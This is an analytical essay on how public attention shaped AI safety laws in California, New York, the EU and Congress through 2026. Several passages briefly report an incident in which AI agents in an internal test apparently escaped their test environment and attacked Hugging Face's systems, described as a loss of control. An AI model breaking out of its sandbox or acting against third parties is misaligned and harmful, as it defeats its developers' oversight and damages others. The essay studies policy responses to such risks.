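| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025, with the committee's changes | SB 53 as signed |
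|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous models** | Release banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| **Outside audits** | Required | Required every year from 2030 | Not required |
| **Ability to shut a model down** | Required | Developers say whether they have it | No specific duty |
| **Theft of a model's weights** | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
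| **Risk assessments of in-house use** | Part of the developer's safety duties | Published | Summaries go to the state confidentially |
| **Who can change which developers are covered** | The new board could change which models were covered | The attorney general | The legislature, with a state department's advice |
| **Highest penalty** | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for repeat offenses | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

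SB 53 kept the safety framework, the whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. It added a report that developers must publish with each new model, and it lets members of the public report incidents. The July version of the bill defined a catastrophe as more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and the signed law lowered that threshold to more than 50.

However, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that most of the late changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". The new text had appeared only late the week before, and the committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to respond. The changes removed whistleblower protection for contractors, so the law doesn't protect an outside tester who discovers a danger. They also barred cities and counties from passing their own frontier AI rules.

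The definition of an incident mattered most in practice. The July 2025 text would have required developers to report a loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property". The legislature later removed those words, and the signed law requires death or bodily injury. Ten months after the removal, in July 2026, Hugging Face suffered a break-in and presumably had to spend money investigating and repairing its systems. Under the earlier text, OpenAI would arguably have owed California a report, depending on how a court interpreted "damage".

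The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group still opposed the bill unless it changed further. They argued that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error was excessive. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The concern about the 15-day deadline is reasonable, but the law lets a company amend its report later.

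These changes fit Culpepper's prediction about content, since few voters could have followed amendments to a definition in the last days of a session. But publicity didn't prevent similar changes to SB 1047, which Wiener weakened in August 2024, partly in response to Anthropic, while people across the country were arguing about it.

### Three explanations for the different results

The two bills had the same author and went to the same governor, and Democrats controlled the legislature both times. This rules out party control as an explanation, but at least three others remain.

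SB 53 may have succeeded because it caused less of a public fight than SB 1047, as advocates of a quiet approach would expect. Famous opponents did make SB 1047 riskier for Newsom to sign. But SB 53 wasn't obscure, since its registered supporters included unions, parents' groups and the activist network Indivisible, and OpenAI lobbied against it. It also asked for less than SB 1047, which gave politicians and companies less to fight about and may explain the quiet.

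SB 53's weaker requirements probably best explain why it was signed. Anthropic told the legislature that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Complying would therefore require few changes from them, while a company that hadn't published a safety framework would have to publish one. SB 1047, by contrast, could have stopped a developer from releasing a model. SB 53 also shared several features with the early bills that Jacobson and colleagues found easy to pass, including an emphasis on transparency, mild policy tools and the backing of academics. In California, these features helped reduce opposition from companies and other Democrats, rather than from Republicans.

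The third possibility is that SB 1047 helped SB 53 pass. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, said after the veto that it had "inspired a national movement for action on AI safety" (California State Senate). He had a reason to call a defeat a success, but there is stronger evidence. Newsom publicly committed to finding another approach in his veto message, and he named the experts the same day. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes SB 53 as the product of the state's second attempt, reflecting the experts' findings. SB 1047 also made SB 53 look moderate, as radical groups sometimes make other groups look moderate.

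So the public fight seems to have put frontier AI on the governor's agenda, and the concessions made SB 53 easy for him to sign. Nobody can say whether he would have signed a bill as mild as SB 53 in 2024, because he never received one. Advocates who try to repeat this sequence also risk delay and a weaker law. California went 15 months without a frontier AI law between the veto and January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, and SB 53 was much weaker than the vetoed bill.

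Judged on the four outcomes, SB 1047 failed to become law, and the companies that disliked it used the public fight to block it. SB 53 passed with modest content and remains in force. The stronger version that OpenAI requested in August 2026 would also cover models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An expert told Fortune (2026) that a stricter law might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. If so, some companies that already comply could come to defend the law, as the refrigerant makers did theirs.

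### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, when SB 53 was still being written. Its sponsor in the Assembly was Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. The act as passed was tougher than the law California ended up with:

- Developers had 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.
- Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.
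- Developers couldn't release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban much like the one in SB 1047.

In New York, a governor who dislikes parts of a bill can agree to sign it if legislative leaders promise to amend it afterward. This let Governor Kathy Hochul and the leaders renegotiate the act in private after both chambers had voted in public, and she could veto it if they didn't agree. She signed it in December 2025 in exchange for promised amendments. The amended version uses much of California's language, drops the ban on risky releases and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps the 72-hour deadline and creates a state office to oversee developers.

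Industry opposition is the most likely reason for the cuts, which removed the ban and the large fines that companies had most reason to fear. Companies also wanted to avoid following different rules in each state, and they could propose the milder text of California's SB 53 instead. In effect, California's law limited how strict New York's could be. Hochul may also have preferred a common standard on its merits, since a developer that has to meet two sets of definitions may spend time on paperwork instead of safety.

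It is harder to show what public support changed. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, and Hochul faced an election in 2026, so a veto would have been awkward. She also signed the RAISE Act about a week after President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws, which suggests that she saw some political benefit in having one. But she could have gotten that benefit from almost any version of the act, because voters who supported AI safety rules were unlikely to know what the maximum fine was.

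This is close to what Culpepper and Gormley would predict, which is that public opinion helps a bill survive and companies decide many of its details. The shorter deadline of 72 hours is only a small improvement, because a developer in OpenAI's position arguably wouldn't have to file a report at all under the definition of an incident that New York shares with California. The new office may matter more in the long run if it gets enough technical staff, because it could argue for better definitions when nobody else is paying attention. The duties in New York's law start in January 2027, so it is too early to judge how well they will last or whether the state will enforce them.

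### ChatGPT and the European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before most people had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by use. For example, it classed software that screened job applicants as "high-risk", but not spam filters. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do both jobs.

Governments had started to discuss this gap before ChatGPT came out, so public attention alone didn't put it on the agenda. But the European Parliament was still working on its version of the law when millions of people began using ChatGPT. Members could then explain to voters why an AI law should cover the model behind the chatbot. The version that the Parliament adopted in June 2023 included specific duties for developers of such models.

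France, Germany and Italy resisted, and in November 2023 they proposed that these developers follow codes of conduct instead, without penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to catch up with American developers, and they warned that strict rules would stop them. Unlike the American companies that lobbied on data protection after the Snowden leaks, Mistral and Aleph Alpha were European, and their own governments argued for them even though AI was in the news every day.

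The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model above its 10^25 threshold, must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties are binding, but the three governments got part of what they wanted because companies can show compliance by following a code of practice.

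Europe's regulator also has more freedom than California's officials to keep the rules current. The California experts' report, quoted by the Assembly committee, notes that the regulator can consider a model's number of users, training data and abilities as well as its computing power. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to dangerous models below the threshold. In California, a state department can only recommend that the legislature update the rules.

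The penalties differ even more. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, compared with at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's AI Act, took effect in July 2026. The National Law Review reported that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It didn't postpone the main duties for general-purpose models, which had begun in August 2025. It also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, a rule that is easy for voters to understand.

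The rules for general-purpose models, which ChatGPT made famous, fall mainly on a small number of developers, several of which already did much of what the law requires. The high-risk rules affect thousands of ordinary companies, from banks to employers, and the technical standards those companies needed weren't ready. These differences are a simpler explanation than fame for why the general-purpose rules lasted. The fate of the American company-ownership law, which covered millions of businesses, supports this explanation.

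Judged by the four outcomes, the general-purpose rules are the most successful of these laws. They passed, they are stricter than California's or New York's, and they have survived one major revision. Attention after ChatGPT's release probably also helped the Parliament block the proposal for codes without penalties. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet about how firmly it will use that power.

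### Enforcement in California

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. It said that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

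This dispute exposes a weakness in the law, which can penalize a developer for breaking its framework but lets the developer write that framework. A promise to "consider" additional safeguards above a certain risk level gives the state almost nothing to check, unlike a promise to "apply" them. A law that depends on companies' promises may therefore encourage them to promise less, unless customers, journalists or officials notice the change.

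California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that August. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A missing incident report is not among the central accusations.

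Public attention may have helped start this case. Bonta is an elected official, and he announced his investigation after weeks of news about the break-in. Wiener and Bores, who wrote the state laws, used the publicity too. On September 4, they and an Illinois legislator, Daniel Didech, publicly called on AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The state laws didn't require such a pact, so it would be voluntary. Still, an attorney general who knew about a break-in this serious might well have investigated it without the headlines.

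Attention has been less useful for getting information. Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, and withheld the full range of incidents it knew about (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations, but if they are accurate, the state still didn't have a full list of what went wrong after four months of publicity, a formal investigation and a lawsuit. A broader reporting duty would at least have required OpenAI to describe the July break-in within 15 days.

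## AI legislation in Congress and election spending

A federal law could require the kind of report that California never got from OpenAI. It could also override the state laws on frontier AI, and in the summer of 2025 Congress came close to doing that without replacing them with any safety requirements.

### How the moratorium lost by 99 to 1

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the president's budget bill, and the House passed the bill. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* notes that preempting state laws with no federal replacement was unprecedented, and that the proposal got further than many of its supporters expected. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's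 *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

The opponents had little in common:

- **State officials** wanted to keep their powers. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, called the plan "federal overreach" and said it would stop Texas from enforcing its law on AI-generated child pornography, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. By then the Senate's version threatened states with the loss of federal funds.
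- **Some Republican senators** worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).
- **Americans for Responsible Innovation** (ARI), which works on AI safety, told the Tribune that states would need to respond to new problems with jobs or online safety.
- **The Center for Democracy and Technology**, a digital rights group, thought the final compromise text might invite a flood of lawsuits and lead to a different patchwork of state rules, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

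ARI's argument there focused on jobs and online safety rather than catastrophe, an approach that McCoy recommends and Leicht distrusts. It had no downside for safety advocates in this case, because everyone in the coalition wanted to delete the provision.

Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate commerce committee, tried to save the moratorium by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. On June 29, they agreed to shorten it to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and voices. But Axios (2025) reported that states would have had to show that these laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have used that clause to challenge almost any exempted law. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day, saying the text could still let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives".

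She then went to Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, and they sponsored an amendment with Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Ed Markey to remove the moratorium. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) reported that at least four Republicans publicly opposed the moratorium by Monday night. The amendment needed a simple majority, so those four and the 47 senators on the Democratic side were enough to pass it.

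The margin therefore exaggerates the opposition. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters had no reason to go on record for it. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. It is fairer to say that the moratorium lost by a handful of Republican votes, and that after months of publicity almost nobody wanted to be seen defending it. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports that Cruz blamed "outside interests".

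### Preemption in the defense bill and by executive order

By November 2025, Republican leaders were circulating new preemption language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they hoped to add it to the annual defense bill, which was how the company-ownership law had passed Congress in 2020. They gave up in December, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for it.

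Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* lists the opponents as child-safety groups, Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon, AI safety advocates and leftists such as Bernie Sanders. An ARI press release quoted in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* also credited state lawmakers, unions and faith leaders. ARI had helped organize the opposition, so it had reason to describe the movement as powerful. Still, many groups were looking for such provisions after July, so one could no longer pass unnoticed inside a larger bill.

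President Trump then acted without Congress, ordering federal officials in December to challenge state AI laws. Such an order can send government lawyers to court, but it can't repeal a state law, and California's and New York's laws stayed on the books. The White House also sent Congress its own preemption bill, which had stalled by April 2026 because Democrats considered it partisan (*White House AI preemption bill stalls as Democrats reject partisan push*).

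Transformer points out that the two attempts in 2025 to override state AI laws offered no meaningful federal standard in exchange. Chemical companies got limits on state regulation in 2016 only by accepting a stronger EPA. The next House proposal on AI was closer to that bargain.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, while still letting them regulate how people use the models. Roll Call reported these details in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption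 of state laws* (2026).

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the Act's sections on frontier models borrowed heavily from the laws of California and New York and from a bill in Illinois, the only one of the three to require outside audits. State legislation therefore gave Congress text to copy, as well as giving companies a reason to want a national rule.

ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor into a ceiling. That week his group began running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Her office had pointed out in the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), which accompanied the draft, that state attorneys general could receive companies' confidential filings and help enforce the federal law. That would protect against lax federal enforcement but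 wouldn't let states respond to dangers Congress hadn't foreseen.

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of their draft about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, numbered H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). As described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, it went beyond California's law in several ways:

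- **Incidents.** The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control would be reportable, with no mention of death or injury.
- **Coverage.** The bill identified large developers mainly by what they spent on AI. A company with $100 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI development would count as large, but it wouldn't under California's $500 million revenue test.
- **Checking.** Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also have to give a licensed private evaluator access to their records at any time.
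- **Emergency powers.** The Commerce Department could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days.
- **Penalties.** Most violations could cost $1 million per day. A developer that hid an incident for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation in California.

Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control. The summary is less precise about the evaluators' test, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent evaluators could easily disagree about that, and a court could have as much trouble with the test as one did with "least burdensome" in the old chemicals law.

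The bill still barred states from adding duties on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and the summary named the three state laws the bill targeted. The online essay *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that the bill also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers, so a company could fire an employee for reporting a danger to the government. Obernolte and Trahan had kept only the parts of the draft that concerned commerce, which may explain the omission.

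Many advocates who had criticized the draft liked the new version. Lori Trahan's office collected their praise in a press release, *What They're Saying*, and credited seven weeks of feedback with narrowing the preemption. Such a release leaves out people who disliked the bill, but it does quote Nathan Calvin of Encode, who called the bill "meaningfully better" while noting unresolved problems. Leicht thought the bill was "actually worth going for".

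Both camps can claim credit for this improvement. Policy experts talked directly with the sponsors' staff, as Leicht recommends, while another group paid for advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Nobody knows how much each contributed. The advertisements were about preemption, not the spending threshold, so the narrower preemption is the change they are most likely to have influenced.

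### Private talks in the Senate

The Senate's main effort was much less public. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, negotiated with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In July they were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to a Punchbowl report summarized in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to halt models.

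A private negotiation in which one company's objections could delay a bill fits Culpepper's account. But the company was asking for a stricter disclosure rule as well as a weaker enforcement power. AI developers disagree with one another and sometimes want regulation, so it is too simple here to predict that industry will get what it wants.

In September, Stan (2026) relayed Reuters' account of the bill's terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, the government could block unsafe models, and companies could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators hadn't published any text, so voters couldn't read the proposal. Reuters' sources were two aides, a person familiar with the talks, and a lobbyist who was taking part in them.

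The talks didn't stay private. Cantwell raised her concerns on social media, as Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked senators for mandatory standards written by the government, independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said that the parties had no agreement and that his committee could act only after the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

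The negotiators disagreed about who would test the models and how much power the government would have, and the July delay came before Cantwell's public criticism. Both facts count against the explanation that a believer in Secret Congress could give, that publicity ruined a promising deal a few weeks before an election, although the timing fits. The state laws also made an agreement harder. After Cantwell published her own framework in October, Londono (2026) responded for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* that any federal law must replace the states' rules, the opposite of what the letter's signers wanted.

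### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

Legislators used the July break-in immediately. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, as saying that "just this week" an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment, and that such incidents shouldn't be kept secret. But she and her colleagues had published the original draft of the bill in June and had been revising it for seven weeks. The break-in gave them a better argument for the bill but probably had little effect on most of its text.

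The November proposals are better evidence that the break-in affected the content of legislation. On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A discussion draft followed within about two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them in-house. Both provisions fit the break-in, in which agents in an internal test attacked a third party, Hugging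 Face.

The break-in seems to have changed what some legislators asked for, but it was not the only influence on them. ARI's letter mentions several incidents that summer and multiple whistleblowers, Democrats had won Congress two weeks before the SAFE outline appeared, and legislators had another year of experience with the subject. By early December, the break-in had not led to a federal law.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

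Two other proposals came from politicians who wanted a public fight. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed their moratorium on new data centers in March. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development. Reason described the act in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

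| Proposal | Sponsors | Main content | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data center moratorium** (March) | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | Pause on new data centers | Not law |
| **Great American AI Act** (June) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Safety frameworks and audits; three-year limit on state laws | Draft; frontier sections became the FRONTIER Act |
| **FRONTIER Act** (July) | Same six | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders; replaces state rules on these subjects | Introduced; Trahan has since revised it |
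| **Senate talks** (summer) | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Duty of care; power to block models; overrides state laws | Stalled in September |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** (September) | Sanders, Casar | Ban on superintelligence and its "precursors" | Not law |
| **Revised FRONTIER Act** (November) | Trahan (D) | Private evaluators and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Obernolte has not formally joined |
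| **SAFE AI Act** (November) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government testing, binding standards and liability | Discussion draft |
| **MONITOR Act** (December) | Senator Adam Schiff (D) | A license before any release of an advanced model | Introduced |

The last three leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Eighteen months earlier, the House had passed a moratorium with no federal standard.

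The SAFE AI Act, the most ambitious of the three bills, would let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research done by AI. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. At the current pace of AI development, the models it first applied to could be very different from the ones its sponsors had in mind. The bill also has only one Republican sponsor, which is weak grounds for calling it bipartisan.

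All of these bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January. Their sponsors can introduce them again, but the new Congress has to start the process over.

### Whether attention blocks more than it passes

By a simple count, public attention has been much more effective at blocking measures than at passing them. Opponents kept preemption out of the budget and defense bills, while advocates of a federal safety law got several bills drafted but none enacted.

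The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because most proposals in Congress fail whether or not they get public attention. In the Washington lobbying study, policy didn't change on most issues. Preemption might have failed in the defense bill without a public campaign, and a safety bill promoted quietly might have failed too. Democratic opposition alone seems to have been enough to stall the White House bill in April 2026.

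The budget bill is a more useful comparison. The moratorium passed the House when few people had noticed it, then lost in the Senate weeks later, after governors, parents' groups and musicians had objected, although Republicans controlled both chambers. This isn't a clean test, because senators answer to whole states, whose laws were at risk. But Blackburn changed her mind about her own compromise within a day, after critics attacked one clause of it, and that is hard to explain without the public attention.

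Blocking also changed what could pass later. Each defeat left the state laws in force, so companies that wanted a single national rule had to offer more in exchange. They offered nothing in 2025, but by July 2026 the proposed deal included audits, incident reports and emergency orders. Outside pressure worked the same way in California's privacy negotiations. This shift took more than a year, and developers not covered by the state laws have no new duties until Congress passes a law.

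### What political money bought

Companies and safety advocates also spent heavily on the midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), the AI industry's group, Leading the Future, lost its only competitive race on election night, the South Carolina Senate contest, while pro-safety groups "won big".

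Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who thought that pro-AI super PACs and Elon Musk got almost nothing for their money. It puts their combined spending for the cycle at nearly half a billion dollars, without a breakdown. Musk has many political interests besides AI, so this figure doesn't measure what the industry spent to influence AI policy.

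The results are also a poor measure of what the money achieved. Few voters chose a candidate because of AI, and Democrats won nearly everywhere that night, including in states they had not expected to win. A group that backed Democrats would have seemed very effective, while one that backed Republicans in close races would have lost most of them whatever it said about AI.

The industry's campaign against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in the state's 12th district, has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a candidate like Bores would have a 50 percent chance of winning without the industry's spending, and an observer thinks it equally likely that the spending cuts his chance to 40 percent or has no effect. She should then be about 55 percent confident that the money matters if he loses, and about 44 percent confident if he wins. She would learn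 little from either result, and in a real race, rival candidates, endorsements and local issues also affect the outcome.

Super PACs may care less about winning one seat than about deterring other legislators. If an industry group spends money to defeat a sponsor of an AI law, others may decide not to sponsor one, and election results won't show this effect. Hashim instead expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's money after November. Two strong bills appeared within about a month, which is consistent with his view, but their sponsors may have been preparing for a Democratic Congress.

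Pro-regulation groups can frighten legislators too. ARI's advertisements in Massachusetts targeted a Democrat who was trying to write a safety law. They may have helped improve the draft, but they also showed other members of Congress that supporters of regulation might attack them for negotiating a compromise.

### What the midterms change in 2027

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that switched from Republicans to Democrats. Democratic committee chairs will decide which AI bills get hearings, and they can subpoena companies. Those subpoenas could produce information about AI incidents even before any reporting law passes.

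Democrats still can't pass an ordinary bill without Republican votes. The day after the election, Hashim thought they might end up with 56 senators and 261 House members. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. President Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. If everyone voted, overriding it would take 67 senators and 290 House members, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

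Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He thinks Trump may blame his advisers for the defeat and sign the bill, and that companies will soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president after 2028. This is possible, but several people would have to change their behavior at once. Newton points to a less encouraging precedent. After the 2016 election, Congress debated social media for years under intense public attention but never passed meaningful regulation.

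According to the theory of Secret Congress, Democrats have a reason to hesitate, because a signing ceremony would give Trump a success. But they will be running Congress and will also have to show voters results. Hashim and colleagues note that Trahan has argued her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards, while Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, has urged his own party to answer voters' worries about AI. If both parties expect to gain from a law, publicity may hurt its chances less.

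The administration is also making rules without Congress. By December it was in effect approving advanced models before release, and a White House body called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Congress could write these practices into law, and the MONITOR Act would nearly do so. Without a law, the next president could drop them as easily as Trump dropped Biden's reporting rules.

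A quiet compromise on preemption now looks very unlikely. Too many groups search each large bill for preemption language, and both sides can pay for advertisements when they find it. The 2028 campaign will make a quiet compromise even harder, since Transformer expects campaign spending on AI to far exceed the midterm total.

But the advertisements are about "a ban on state AI legislation", and few of the people who see them will ask whether the theft of a model must be reported even if no one has been hurt yet. Staff, companies and policy groups can still settle that clause privately in committee offices. They improved much of a federal bill this way between June and July 2026, while the argument over preemption continued in public.
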